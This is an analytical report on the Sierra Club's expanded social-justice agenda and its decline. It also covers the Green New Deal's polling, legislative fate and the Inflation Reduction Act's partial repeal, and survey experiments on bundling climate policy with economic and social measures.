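The new agenda and the new costs were partly connected. The Club's leaders expanded its aims and its workforce in the same years, with the same money, and some of the new employees presumably worked on the new aims. The budget documents described by the Times do not show how much of the doubling went to equity work, environmental work and ordinary pay rises. But most of the 108 equity positions were reassignments, which suggests that the largest known commitment to the wider agenda was not the largest source of new spending.

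### Conflict inside the Club

Leadership trouble made 2025 much worse. Brown (2025) reported that more than 100 employees had written to the board that Jealous was not prepared to lead the Club through a second Trump administration. Inside Climate News' *Layoffs, Votes of No Confidence and a Leader on Leave* reported that in July the Club would not explain why he was on leave. A union representative said the union's nine complaints had ended in a deal with the leadership to avert a strike. The board later fired Jealous over allegations of sexual harassment and mismanagement, according to Semafor's *The Sierra Club has a plan to fight Trump*.

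None of this can have started the decline, because Jealous arrived in January 2023 and, by the Times' account, the Club had exhausted its finances by 2022. The first of the three rounds of layoffs and most of the loss of casual supporters probably came before he could have had much effect. Gelles also described the Club as still trying to move past earlier disputes over its founder John Muir, the killing of George Floyd and the #MeToo movement.

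Zasloff thinks that the wider agenda caused the infighting, or at least that both had the same source. He argues that donors and founders of liberal organisations tend to be liberals, while their staff are younger, further to the left, and willing to accept lower pay for a cause. He also points to group polarisation, in which people who broadly agree push one another towards more extreme positions than any of them held at the start. Members who share a belief in racial justice will find it awkward to oppose a plan presented as racial justice, even if they doubt that it belongs in the budget.

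Dougherty's lone objection in 2019 is the sort of event this theory would predict, but it would also have happened if the other directors had simply thought the plan was good. Zasloff did not measure anyone's views before and after the Club's discussions, and his main comparison is his own experience as a fellow at another organisation. His account is plausible, but it explains how a board might adopt a wider agenda better than why supporters would leave.

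The best evidence that the agenda itself put people off is testimony, such as a reply to Zasloff's post from a former volunteer who had led outings for the Club and donated to it. The volunteer recalled that, after Floyd's death, national headquarters had to approve all communications, and each had to carry a preamble on racial injustice that was often longer than the message. The Club also issued a language guide that warned staff against the words "vibrant" and "hardworking". These rules made it harder to announce a hike clearly, but one blog comment is weak evidence of how many members felt the same way.

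Another commenter, who was still a member, wrote that chapters were devoting thousands of volunteer hours to climate, habitat and clean water. The Club has 64 chapters, each with its own local work. A donor who knows the Club from its national emails would probably notice a statement from headquarters about labour rights far more than a member whose main contact is with a chapter.

According to the Times, the Club's members ranked climate first in its own survey. This makes the reallocation of staff look unwise, since the Club knew what its members most wanted, but a ranking does not show whether they opposed the causes they placed lower. Someone who puts climate first and racial justice last may still approve of both, and would leave only if racial justice seemed to be displacing climate.

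### What the Club's defenders say

Blackford rejects the Times' explanation, and told Semafor that she "adamantly disagrees" that the Club had become distracted. In *Letter From Executive Director Loren Blackford on Recent NYT Coverage* (2025), she told colleagues that the article was a "hit piece", though she acknowledged that some of them had found it a vindication or a wake-up call. She also wrote of the need to learn and heal after some difficult years. She had served on the Club's board for two decades, so she was defending decisions she had helped to make.

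Karpf, who defends the Club in *Every generation gets to recreate the environmental movement*, is more independent, though also an insider. He sat on the board from 2004 to 2010 and rejoined in May 2024, after the main decisions to expand. He admits he would not have stood for election again if he had thought all was well. But he writes that the article bears little resemblance to the Club he knows or to its real problems, and he doubts that social justice explains those problems.

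The staff union's representative, Dylan Plummer, blamed management, saying that by "casting off experienced professional staff, the Club is undermining its own mission". If that is right, the layoffs did more damage to environmental work than the equity programme did. The union has an obvious interest in saying so, but its argument is sound in one respect, since laid-off campaigners, unlike reassigned staff, usually cannot return to a forest campaign when priorities change.

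The records show that the wider agenda took up staff time and board attention, and it probably added to the conflict inside the Club. The case that it caused the deficit is weaker, because falling donations and doubled labour costs could have done so on their own. Its effect on membership could have been anything from minor to substantial.

### Narrower organisations over the same years

Comparing the Sierra Club with environmental groups that kept a narrower agenda could help settle the membership question, because the end of Trump's first term and the competition for donors affected those groups too. If comparable groups lost 20% of their dues-paying members while the Sierra Club lost 27%, only 7 percentage points of the Club's loss would need an explanation specific to the Club. If the other groups had instead grown by 5%, the gap would be 32 points. Even then, the Club's leadership troubles,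 and not only its agenda, could explain the gap.

Critics on the right have compared the Sierra Club with the Nature Conservancy, which stayed with conservation and raised $1.48 billion, more than eight times the Club's revenue in fiscal 2023. The size of the gap is not evidence about the effect of scope, because the two organisations raise money differently. The Conservancy buys and manages land, which attracts very large gifts and grants, and its donors can deduct what they give from their taxes. Donors cannot deduct gifts to the Sierra Club itself, which is organised to lobby and endorse candidates. The Conservancy was also much richer than the Club well before the Club took up social justice.

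A proper comparison would use changes since 2016 in dues-paying membership and small donations, excluding bequests and land deals. It would also need groups that recruit and campaign as the Club does. A land trust that avoids partisan fights would probably gain little from Trump's first election and lose little afterwards, and people could easily mistake that stability for a reward for staying focused.

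### The Club in 2026

The Sierra Club was still operating in February 2026, when it went to court in a case that could decide the long-term future of federal climate regulation. Semafor described the case as one of the Club's biggest challenges to Trump in his second term. The Club's membership and revenue had been falling, and it was still divided over how closely to work with groups focused on labour, racial equity and LGBTQ rights.

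The Sierra Club's autumn appeal returned to its older causes. *Sierra Club Launches Fall Drive, Warns of Public Lands Rollbacks Under Trump* (2026) describes an October membership drive, ahead of the midterm elections, to pay for lawsuits and local organising. The Club told potential members that it had helped to block a road through a wildlife refuge in Alaska and toxic mining near Minnesota's Boundary Waters. Every victory it listed concerned land or wildlife. It asked for 640 new members, one for each million acres of public land.

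## The Green New Deal in polls, votes and laws

In 2018, while the Sierra Club was widening its agenda, it joined discussions of a plan to put unemployed Americans to work on climate projects. The plan's main advocate was the Sunrise Movement, a climate group led by young people. It wanted the federal government to employ anyone who asked for a job, with much of the work devoted to cutting emissions and preparing for a hotter climate. According to The Nation's *The Secret Weapon in the Fight Against Climate Change*, this guarantee was the main difference between the Green New Deal and earlier green-jobs schemes.

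### Why Sunrise wanted a job guarantee

In May 2018, two Sunrise leaders argued in *It’s Time for the Climate Movement to Embrace a Federal Jobs Guarantee* (Prakash and Meyerhoff 2018) that a fast transition from fossil fuels would require deficit spending and a larger government, and that a popular jobs programme was the most promising way to get the public to accept both. They hoped this frame extension would also build a coalition by healing a rift with unions and winning allies in the racial justice movement.

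Prakash and Meyerhoff cited a polling firm that called the guarantee one of the most popular issues it had ever polled. The numbers were more modest, with 52% in favour and 29% against, according to *Climate Jobs for All* (2018), a discussion paper from Labor Network for Sustainability, one of Sunrise's partners. The paper also cites a poll in which 51% of eligible voters were more likely to back a candidate who promised a green job guarantee, against 48% for a candidate who promised fully renewable energy by 2030, a small gain for such an expensive addition. More encouragingly for Sunrise, Trump voters split almost evenly on the green job guarantee, with 35% in favour and 36% opposed.

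Jeremy Brecher, who wrote the paper, favoured the idea but set out the doubts at length. Economists questioned whether the government could manage so many jobs, and unions in well-paid trades had less to gain than unions of low-paid workers. He thought the plan might unite environmentalists and labour within the Democratic Party, or set the party's corporate wing against the rest. Evan Weber of Sunrise said the group's top goal for the next two years was to push the job guarantee up the political agenda. Putting an employment policy first looks like a dilution of the group's climate focus, unless the policy also brought climate action.

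The plan included health care to make it less risky for workers to leave old industries for new ones. Rhiana Gunn-Wright, who worked on the Green New Deal at the think tank New Consensus, pointed out that many Americans stay in a job because it provides their health insurance. Axios' *Why the Green New Deal tries to solve everything* (2019) also reports her prediction that the package would be harder to repeal, because voters would associate the climate measures with their own jobs and health care.

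### What the resolution contained

Ocasio-Cortez introduced the non-binding resolution, *H. Res. 109* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2019), on 7 February 2019. Most of its climate measures are in the second part, which lists 14 projects for the ten-year mobilisation. These measures include meeting all of the country's power demand from clean, renewable and zero-emission sources, upgrading every existing building, and removing as much pollution from factories, farms and transport as is technically feasible.

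The fourth part lists 15 further goals. The best known is a guaranteed job with a family-sustaining wage, medical leave, paid vacations and a secure retirement. Others are stronger union rights, high-quality health care, adequate housing, higher education, protection from monopolies, and the consent of indigenous peoples to decisions that affect them. House leaders sent the resolution to 11 committees.

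The division between the two lists is approximate. The climate projects include universal access to healthy food, and the later goals include research on clean energy. In the preamble, the sponsors described falling life expectancy, stagnant wages and inequality as crises related to climate change, so they were widening the definition of the problem as well as bundling policies. Critics who called the social measures irrelevant were disputing that wider definition.

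### The case for climate policy alone

Many of these critics also wanted drastic cuts in emissions. The Washington Post's editorial *Want a Green New Deal?* told policymakers to concentrate on decarbonising quickly and efficiently, and not to "muddle this aspiration with other social policy", however desirable. Stephen Stromberg, who wrote the editorial, told PRI (2019) that the government should start with a high price on carbon and use mandates and public spending to fill the gaps. He worried that money and labour would go to projects that only seemed to help, such as high-speed rail, which California had tried to build with little success.

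A commentary in Fortune (2019) objected on more technical grounds that fairness and lower emissions need largely separate policy instruments. A carbon tax, for example, can cut emissions but does not provide health insurance. Pursuing both goals in one bill therefore has to be justified on political grounds, or by a link such as the one Gunn-Wright drew between insurance and changing jobs.

In *A proposal for an Alternative Green New Deal* (Noahpinion, 2019), the economics columnist Noah Smith objected mainly to the Green New Deal's cost. He feared that large deficits would damage the economy and, with it, the climate effort. He also thought the plan focused too much on American emissions, which were about 14% of the world's total, a falling share. He proposed raising the federal energy research agency's budget from about $300 million to $30 billion a year, so that poorer countries could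 adopt the resulting technology. But he also included universal health insurance and cheaper college in his own plan, to "sweeten the deal politically". He accepted that a climate plan might need to include other causes, but disagreed with Ocasio-Cortez about which ones and how much they should cost.

Ed Markey, the Green New Deal's Senate sponsor, had co-sponsored a major carbon-pricing bill in 2009 that never became law. The failure of that narrower plan helps to explain why activists wanted to try something else, though it does not prove that narrow bills cannot pass, since the country was in a severe recession at the time.

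### How quickly Republican support fell

In the first major poll on the Green New Deal, 81% of registered voters supported the plan. Support was 92% among Democrats and 64% among Republicans. Abel Gustafson and colleagues (2019), from Yale and George Mason universities, surveyed 966 voters for this poll between 28 November and 11 December 2018, before the resolution existed. They surveyed a new sample of 1,097 voters between 29 March and 9 April 2019, according to Business Insider.

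Breaking the parties down by ideology shows where support fell. The December figures come from Mother Jones' *The Green New Deal Is Really Popular*, and the April figures come from Gizmodo.

| | December 2018 | April 2019 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democrats | 93% | 96% | +3 |
| Moderate and conservative Democrats | 90% | 88% | −2 |
| Moderate and liberal Republicans | 75% | 64% | −11 |
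| Conservative Republicans | 57% | 32% | −25 |

The gap between the two ends of the table grew from 36 points to 64 in four months. Almost all of the change came from Republicans, since nearly all Democrats already supported the Green New Deal.

In December, respondents judged a much narrower plan than the later resolution. MPR News' *Climate wind shift?* (2018) reported that the description they read covered clean electricity within ten years, upgrades to energy grids, buildings and transport, and job training. It did not mention a job guarantee, health care or housing. It began with the supporters' claim that the plan would create jobs and strengthen the economy, according to Exploring the Problem Space's *Majorities of both parties support Green New Deal* (2018), and gave no cost. The 81% figure is good evidence that voters liked clean energy and infrastructure when they had heard only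 favourable things about them, but no evidence that they liked the resolution's wider package.

Grist reports that 82% of respondents had not heard of the plan at that point. By April 59% had, and the people who had heard the most about it were largely its opponents. Among conservative Republicans, 38% had heard "a lot", compared with 17% of liberal Democrats, according to Courthouse News (2019). Fox News covered the plan more than CNN and MSNBC combined before the Senate vote, and some of its commentators falsely claimed that the plan would eliminate aeroplanes and steak.

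Pacific Standard's *Did Fox News Quash Republican Support for the Green New Deal?* explains that support fell much further among Republicans who regularly watched Fox than among those who did not. Gustafson's team warned that regular viewers may also follow politics more closely and get news from other conservative outlets. Some might have turned against the plan without Fox, once they learned who had proposed it. The team also questioned different people each time, so it could not track how any one viewer's opinion changed.

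Republicans learned several things about the Green New Deal that winter, including that it contained a job guarantee and that Ocasio-Cortez championed it. Defenders in Common Dreams (2019) complained that much of the controversy came from a fact sheet her office had given to reporters and had nothing to do with the resolution. Gustafson's surveys cannot separate the effects of the added causes, the sponsor and the false claims.

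The name "Green New Deal" eventually lowered support by itself. Kathryn McConnell's *‘The Green New Deal’ as partisan cue* (2022) found that attaching the name to a climate package lowered support by 9.1 percentage points in a 2021 survey experiment with 1,203 people in the rural West. Fewer than 1% of the people she tried to reach took part, and only about a third of the region's rural residents are Democrats, so the figure may not apply elsewhere. The result does show that the name had become a partisan cue. Testing whether the contents would also have lowered support under a neutral name requires experiments that vary the contents, such as the one by Marshall and colleagues.

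### An older divide

Democrats and Republicans were divided over climate change long before the Sunrise leaders published their case for a job guarantee in May 2018. *The Political Divide on Climate Change* (Dunlap, McCright and Yarosh, 2016) traced the split through Gallup's annual polls. In 2001, Democrats were 17 points more likely than Republicans to attribute global warming to human activity. The gap was 32 points by 2008 and 41 by 2016. In March 2018, Gallup (2018) found that 89% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans held this view, a gap of 54 points.

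Politicians split by party along with their voters. Dunlap and his co-authors tracked this using the scores that the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, gives members of Congress for their votes. In 1970 Republicans were only modestly less environmentalist than Democrats, but by 2015 they voted almost unanimously against environmental positions.

An earlier Gallup analysis dated the widening of the partisan gap on climate to the late 1990s, when conservative commentators attacked the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, an international agreement to cut emissions. Dunlap and colleagues emphasise the Republican Party's growing hostility to regulation and an organised campaign by fossil-fuel companies, think tanks and conservative media to cast doubt on climate science. That campaign intensified in 2009 against a carbon-pricing bill without a job guarantee.

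Gallup found that Democrats and Republicans were still moving apart on climate change in 2021. The gap between them on whether humans cause global warming had already grown by 13 points between 2016 and 2018, so further growth cannot simply be attributed to the Green New Deal.

But people who disagree about the science do not always disagree about policy. In 2018 nearly twice as many Republicans supported the plan in Gustafson's survey as told Gallup that humans were causing global warming. Many Republicans apparently wanted clean power for other reasons, and the Green New Deal may have helped to spread the partisan divide over the science to clean power, where the parties had agreed more. It is hard to tell how much they had agreed, because the survey described the plan favourably. When Gallup asked in March 2019 about reducing the use of fossil fuels, only 37% of Republicans were in favour.

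### The Senate vote of March 2019

Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader in the Senate, wrote a binding version of the Green New Deal resolution and called a vote on whether to take it up, without holding hearings. Inside Climate News' *Senate's Green New Deal Vote* describes this as a trap for the six Democratic senators running for president, who had all co-sponsored Markey's original. They had to either back the plan outright and risk losing moderate voters, or reveal that their support was conditional.

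On 26 March no senator voted in favour, 57 voted against and 43 answered "present" to protest at the manoeuvre, according to Senate Democrats' *Wrap Up for Tuesday, March 26, 2019* (2019). Democrats Joe Manchin, Kyrsten Sinema and Doug Jones voted no, as did Angus King, an independent who usually sided with their party.

The plan's breadth gave opponents grounds to attack it. *Democrats Refuse to Vote for Green New Deal They Endorsed* (del Guidice, 2019) reports that Senator John Thune called it a "socialist fantasy" that would extend government control from medicine to home heating. Even Lisa Murkowski, a Republican who wanted some action on climate, thought the plan would distract from a necessary conversation. She preferred to support nuclear energy and carbon capture.

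A narrower resolution introduced at the same time stated that climate change is real and mainly caused by humans, and called for immediate action, without mentioning jobs or health care. Every Democrat in the Senate co-sponsored it, including Manchin, but Susan Collins of Maine was the only Republican who did. In the Senate of 2019, including social goals lost the movement a few moderate allies, but there does not seem to have been a large group of Republicans who could have been persuaded without them.

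### From Build Back Better to the Inflation Reduction Act

The job guarantee stayed on Sunrise's agenda after Joe Biden became president. In March 2021 the group began a campaign for "good jobs for all", which by then included jobs caring for old people and teaching small children, Common Dreams (2021) reported. Grist linked the campaign to the money in Biden's infrastructure plan for training workers. Training was a small part of what Sunrise had asked for, and Congress never seriously considered the guarantee.

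Biden's main attempt at a bundle was the Build Back Better bill, which combined clean-energy incentives with child care, preschool, paid leave and payments to parents. The House passed it in November 2021. The next month, Manchin announced that he would vote against it, citing inflation and the national debt. The Senate was evenly divided, so the Democrats could not pass the bill without his vote.

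In August 2022 Congress passed a smaller bundle, the Inflation Reduction Act. It kept most of the clean-energy incentives and dropped the programmes for children and parents. It also allowed Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, to negotiate some drug prices, extended subsidies for private health insurance, and imposed a minimum tax on large corporations. No Republican voted for it (Hogg 2025, *How the Inflation Reduction Act May Take a Similar Path*). One estimate puts the clean-energy tax incentives at up to $730 billion over ten years.

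Democrats used reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass tax and spending bills by a simple majority. They could have used it for the energy credits alone, but adding health care and the corporate tax probably helped the bill pass, since they had no votes to spare. Savings on drugs and revenue from the tax covered the cost of the credits, which mattered to Manchin, and colleagues who cared more about health than climate had their own reason to vote yes.

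The failure of Build Back Better shows the limit of that strategy. It had similar climate provisions and many more social ones, and it lost a senator's vote that the smaller bill won. The additions that survived either paid for themselves or had strong support from every Democratic senator. A climate-only bill might have passed too, but Congress never voted on one.

### Whether benefits to Republican districts protected the law

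Democrats hoped that the Inflation Reduction Act would bring factories, solar farms and jobs to conservative areas, and that the companies and workers there would press Republicans to keep the law's tax credits. The plan did not depend on voters liking climate policy or even knowing about it, and in July 2023, according to Brookings, 71% of Americans had heard little or nothing about the law.

Most of the money was expected to go to Republican-controlled districts, as the theory required. CSIS's *Can Local Economic Interests Affect Congressional Votes on Climate?* puts their share at 85% of investment and 68% of jobs. Inside Climate News' *What Does the ‘Big Beautiful’ Debate Tell Us About the Politics* points out that much of the investment would have gone to such areas regardless of strategy, because they had open land and the Southeast was growing fast.

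Early in 2025 many observers expected the strategy to work. *Who will oppose a repeal of the Inflation Reduction Act* (Mihan and Fankhauser, 2025) named 32 House Republicans who might resist a full repeal. In February a Semafor writer thought Biden's climate legacy would probably survive for the time being. But Republican members who defended the credits in private said little in public, according to e-mc2.gr's *Clean energy spending boosts GOP districts*. In May House Republicans introduced a bill that would effectively repeal the law, according to McCarthy's *Republicans take aim at clean energy boom benefiting GOP most*.

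President Trump signed the final version on 4 July 2025. The House had passed it by 218 votes to 214, with only two Republicans voting against it. If two more had done so, the vote would have tied and the bill would have failed. Frank Maisano of the law firm Bracewell (2025) told The Washington Post that supporters had tried every tactic that normally works, but that all of them fell short against Trump's political machine.

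The repeal was also bundled with other policies. The same bill extended large tax cuts and paid for immigration enforcement, so a Republican who wanted to save a battery factory had to vote against most of the party's programme. Local interests might have counted for more in a separate vote on the credits. Many of the promised jobs also did not exist yet, so there were fewer workers to lobby Congress against the repeal.

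Some of the energy provisions survived. Congress ended the credits for buying electric cars in September 2025 and limited those for wind and solar to projects that start construction by July 2026 or finish by the end of 2027. CSIS considered this close to a full repeal for wind and solar. Credits for nuclear power, geothermal energy, battery storage and carbon capture remained, with new restrictions on ties to countries such as China. These included both technologies that Murkowski had favoured in 2019. Since wind and solar projects were also concentrated in Republican areas, a technology's political reputation seems to have mattered more than its location.

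Gunn-Wright's prediction about durability did not come true either, although the law was a weak test because it lacked the guarantees she had in mind. Medicare kept its power to negotiate drug prices while the wind and solar credits were being phased out. The extra health insurance subsidies lapsed at the end of 2025. Legislators could decide on each measure separately, so a popular measure did not protect an unpopular one.

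### The complaint about overloaded projects

Other critics of Biden's programmes focus on what happens after a law passes. In 2023 the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein complained of "everything-bagel liberalism", in which officials attach so many worthy goals to a project that it becomes slow and expensive to build. The Daily Climate's *Republicans weigh clean energy incentives as political winds shift* quotes a similar complaint about "a real perfectionism" under Biden. Even voters who approve of each goal may lose patience if nothing gets built.

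The tax credits were larger for developers who met labour and sourcing conditions. A solar farm that cost $100 million earned a basic credit of $6 million. If the developer paid prevailing local wages and employed enough apprentices, the credit rose to $30 million. Using enough American-made steel and equipment added another $10 million. The conditions were optional, but a developer who ignored the labour rules gave up four-fifths of the main credit. Other programmes had to count towards Justice40's target for disadvantaged communities.

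Each condition took time to document, and domestic equipment often cost more than imports. It is harder to say whether this slowed construction much, because solar developers also waited years for permits and grid connections, which had nothing to do with wages or apprentices.

Defenders reply that without these goals there would have been no law to implement. Construction unions had often sided with pipeline companies against environmentalists, and the wage rules gave them a stake in clean energy. Prakash and Meyerhoff had wanted to end this conflict, and there is some evidence that the rules helped. In 2025 the main federation of American building trades unions condemned the repeal as a threat to its members' jobs. The unions could not stop the repeal, but a decade earlier they would have had little reason to fight for solar credits.

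Both sides may be right, but about different goals. A wage standard that wins a union's support has a clear political benefit, while a reporting requirement that no organised group would miss adds work for the developer without winning any allies. The reply is therefore a good defence of conditions that win allies, but not of adding one for every cause that somebody in the coalition supports.

### Energy costs in 2025 and 2026

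As the credits came under attack, their defenders talked less about climate and more about electricity bills. In 2025 the Citizens' Climate Lobby told members of Congress that repeal could raise household bills by about 10% over the next decade, as e-mc2.gr reported. The group also argued that AI's growth would require a lot of new power, which wind and solar could supply cheaply.

Candidates took up the same concern. In November 2025 Mikie Sherrill, a Democrat, won the race for governor of New Jersey after promising to freeze electricity rates, and Democrats won two seats on the commission that regulates Georgia's utilities. Democrats did well in many elections that autumn, so these results don't show how much the message helped. In 2026 Ocasio-Cortez, a sponsor of the Green New Deal, campaigned on energy costs too, when she and Sanders put utility prices among the conditions of their data-centre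 moratorium.

This is still frame extension, but with a single concern that nearly every household shares and that is not obviously partisan. It commits the movement to much less than the 2019 resolution did. The movement could also lose support wherever gas is cheaper, since a voter who joined because of electricity bills would have no reason to prefer solar there.

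## Survey experiments on combining climate policy with other policies

The polls on the Green New Deal could not show whether Republicans turned against its contents, its sponsor or its name. Survey experiments can separate these influences because researchers decide what each respondent reads. Two American teams have tested climate packages this way, and their results seem to conflict. In *Combining climate, economic, and social policy builds public support for climate action*, Bergquist, Mildenberger and Stokes (2020) found that adding economic and social reforms made climate packages more popular. Marshall and colleagues tested four kinds of additions and found that two lowered support and none raised it.

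### Two ways to test a bundle

A conjoint experiment tests many policies at once. Researchers divide a package into parts, such as a climate measure, an economic measure and a social measure, and write several options for each part, often including "none". A computer picks the options at random, and each respondent judges a few of the resulting packages. The choice is random, so packages with a job guarantee contain on average the same mix of other measures as packages without one. If respondents support 56% of packages that include a job guarantee and 45% of those with no economic measure, the guarantee has raised support by 11 percentage points.

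Conjoint experiments make good use of a small sample. Bergquist and colleagues tested 40 policies on 2,476 Americans in two such experiments. Splitting the sample into a separate group for each policy would have left only about 60 people per group. However, each policy's measured effect is an average across packages with different combinations of other policies, including combinations that no legislator would propose.

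In a simple paired design, each treatment group sees a climate policy with one addition, and a control group sees the policy alone. Marshall and colleagues preferred this design because it resembles ordinary polling and because the public usually has only a few bundles to consider at a time. The design can test far fewer additions than a conjoint experiment.

Both designs measure support for the whole package. Adding a minimum wage increase may make people like a climate bill more without making them like its climate measures more. This difference is important to a movement that wants lasting support for its original cause, though it matters little to an advocate who only needs the bill to pass.

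### Job guarantees, retraining and union jobs

Bergquist and colleagues ran their survey online in the summer of 2019. Support was 6 to 14 percentage points higher for packages that included a job guarantee, retraining for fossil-fuel workers or unionised clean-energy jobs than for packages with no economic measure, according to Climate Advocacy Lab's summary. In an article quoted by Common Dreams (2020), the researchers reported that, on average, economic measures added 12 points and some social measures, such as affordable housing and a $15 minimum wage, added 11.

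Support rose more among Democrats than among Republicans, which widened the gap between the parties, but none of the economic measures lowered Republican support. Adding economic and social measures raised support especially among people of colour. Government-run health insurance and free college made the package more popular overall but reduced Republican support.

Polling showed that Republican support for the Green New Deal had fallen steeply by April 2019, a few months before this survey, but did not establish why. If a job guarantee did not put Republicans off that summer, it was probably not the main reason for the fall. The plan's promise of health care is a more likely reason, and its sponsor and hostile news coverage may have mattered more than either policy.

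### Four additions to a climate policy

Marshall and colleagues surveyed 2,521 American adults, half of them liberals and half conservatives, between 26 August and 7 September 2021. Everyone judged four climate policies, one at a time: a carbon tax that returned its revenue to taxpayers in monthly cheques, federal funding for energy research, a tax incentive for renewable energy and efficiency, and a requirement that 80% of electricity be carbon-free by 2030. One of the five groups of respondents saw these policies alone, and the other four saw each policy with an addition.

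The researchers modelled the additions on real bills and programmes:

- Social justice meant a commission on justice and equity, a commission to monitor how policies affect women and racial minorities, or a rule giving at least a quarter of new infrastructure contracts to businesses owned by women or minorities.
- Economic redistribution meant higher taxes on households earning more than $400,000, monthly cash payments, a public health insurance option, or support for unions and well-paid union jobs in clean energy.
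- Infrastructure meant better roads, bridges and railways.
- Paused regulation meant a halt to new rules from the EPA. A carbon-tax bill of 2019 had offered conservatives the same concession.

Respondents chose one of four answers, which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 ("strongly oppose") to 1 ("strongly support"). Each step is a third of a point, so average support would fall by 0.05 if 15 in every 100 respondents moved one step towards opposition.

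| Added to the climate policy | Change in average support | Liberals' support | Conservatives' support | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Social justice | −0.05 | 0.725 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Economic redistribution | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| Infrastructure | −0.01 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| Paused regulation | −0.08 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.13 |

The change in average support covers the whole sample. The other columns exclude people who called themselves only "somewhat" liberal or conservative, so the figures in each row of those columns are based on about 250 people.

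Only the losses in support from social justice and paused regulation were statistically significant. Adding infrastructure barely changed average support. That result fits neither frame extension, which predicts that a popular, nonpartisan addition such as better roads will raise support, nor niche theory, which predicts that it will lower it.

Adding a pause on regulation halved the gap in support between liberals and conservatives, from 0.27 to 0.13, almost entirely because liberals' support fell by 0.12. Conservatives' support rose by only 0.02, which was not statistically significant. Judged by the gap alone, this was the best of the four bundles, but it also lost the most support.

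The gap grew from 0.27 to 0.35 with social justice, mainly because conservatives' support dropped by 0.07. This change is less certain than the one with paused regulation, because chance alone would produce a difference at least as large about 8% of the time, compared with 0.4% for paused regulation. The fall in average support is more certain than the change in the gap.

Moderates seem to have disliked both liberal and conservative additions to climate policy. Pausing regulation lowered support by 0.12 among somewhat liberal people and by 0.07 among somewhat conservative people, even though the second group was part of the intended audience. Social justice measures lowered it by 0.09 among the somewhat conservative and perhaps 0.05 among the somewhat liberal.

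In UC Santa Barbara's *Climate change policies lose popularity when combined with pausing regulations*, researcher Leaf Van Boven attributes the lost support to negativity bias. That is plausible, but the team never asked respondents what they thought of the additions on their own. The pause in regulation may have lowered liberals' support more than it raised conservatives' because liberals disliked it strongly, or because conservatives did not care much about it.

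### Why the two studies differ

The results seem to conflict largely because the studies use "social" differently. The social measures that raised support in 2019 included affordable housing and a higher minimum wage, which Marshall and colleagues would presumably have classed as redistribution. Their own social justice measures concerned equity, race and gender. Affordable housing could therefore raise support even if a commission on racial minorities lowered it. Matt Burgess, another member of the team, told UC Santa Barbara that the average American is economically liberal and socially conservative, which would account for both results.

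The economic measures added 12 points in one study and nothing in the other, but the studies tested different sets of measures. Both included union jobs, but the 2021 additions did not include a job guarantee or retraining. The public insurance option resembled a policy that had reduced Republican support in 2019, though it was milder. Marshall and colleagues also averaged their four economic measures, so opposite effects could have cancelled out. For example, the average would have been zero if union jobs had raised support by 0.06 and each of the other three had lowered it by 0.02.

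The estimate of zero is also imprecise. With a standard error of about 0.02, the true effect could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.04 and +0.04. If 12 people in every 100 had moved from slight opposition to slight support, the average would have risen by 0.04. A 12-point gain is therefore at the edge of the plausible range, while a 6-point gain is well within it. Liberals became slightly more favourable, much as Democrats had in the earlier study, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Results were similar when the answers were reduced to "support" or "oppose", so the four-point scale is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

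The survey task may have affected the results. People in a conjoint experiment judge several packages, some with a job guarantee and some without, so they can easily notice the difference. In the paired design, nobody saw the same climate policy both with and without its addition. Many conjoints also ask which of two packages people prefer. A job guarantee can help a package win that comparison even among people who would have supported both packages, or neither, if asked about each separately. Gains in a conjoint can therefore overstate how many people would switch from opposing a package to supporting it.

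Climate Advocacy Lab describes the 2019 packages as hypothetical, whereas Marshall and colleagues based theirs on actual policies. The difference is smaller than this suggests, because the $15 minimum wage and the job guarantee in the 2019 packages were also real demands.

The two years between the surveys are harder to rule out as an explanation. By September 2021 Democrats were trying to pass Build Back Better, so some respondents may have recognised a bundle of climate and welfare measures as Biden's.

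Marshall and colleagues deliberately left out party labels and costs, so the conservatives who turned against the social justice bundle were reacting to its content or to who they thought had written it. A label would probably have made their reaction worse, as the name "Green New Deal" did in McConnell's survey the same year.

The results most likely differ because the teams tested different economic measures and the later study could have missed a modest gain. To measure the effect of the design itself, researchers would have to split one sample randomly in half and test the same measures on both halves, using a conjoint for one and paired policies for the other.

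### Additions that offset a policy's own costs

European evidence is more favourable to bundling, at least when the added policies help people bear the costs of the transition. In December 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had pushed up energy prices, researchers ran a conjoint experiment in seven European countries. Each respondent judged four government packages that varied in energy strategy, compensation for households and workers, and funding source. Respondents most favoured packages that combined renewable energy with social transfers and progressive taxes.

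Voters on the left and in the centre preferred this combination, but voters on the right did not. The researchers doubted that left-wing parties could easily build a coalition on this support, because part of their traditional working-class base was opposed. The researchers introduced the survey by telling respondents that climate policies were needed and that governments must also protect jobs and incomes, which may have encouraged respondents to favour packages that did both.

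Swiss researchers reached a similar conclusion in *From Values to Votes*, a post about two conjoint experiments. They grouped people by their views on fairness. About half moderately supported all the fairness principles, about 40% strongly favoured principles that reduce inequality, and the small remainder cared mostly about overall well-being. All three groups rejected packages that relied on markets and ignored inequality, but accepted firm rules combined with protection for poorer households. Exempting those households made even carbon taxes and fossil fuel bans more acceptable. The weakest packages were the least popular.

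Compensation of this kind is more closely connected to climate policy than a commission on racial equity is. An exemption can address a family's worry that a carbon tax will raise its heating bill. In France, anger at a tax that seemed to fall hardest on poorer households set off the Yellow Vest protests of 2018. The American job guarantee and retraining schemes are also partly compensation, because they offer jobs or training to workers who would lose their jobs in the transition.

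However, adding a weak measure does little to raise support for an unpopular policy. *Economic and behavioural policy coupling has divergent effects on electric vehicle adoption* describes an experiment in four countries that combined carbon taxes with climate labels. Among liberals, a high carbon tax lowered predicted support from 57% to 25%, and adding a mandatory label raised it only to 33%. Among conservatives, support fell from 65% to 18% and recovered to 26% with the label. The label thus recovered a quarter of the support lost among liberals and about a sixth of that lost among conservatives. Labels give people information rather than money, so cash compensation might have recovered more.

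### Whether people want packages at all

Long packages could also lose support because people find them confusing. *The effects of policy design complexity on public support for climate policy* (Fesenfeld, 2022) tested this with 9,115 people in the United States and Germany. The policies aimed to reduce meat consumption and the use of fossil-fuel cars. Some respondents judged single measures, while others judged combinations of the same measures.

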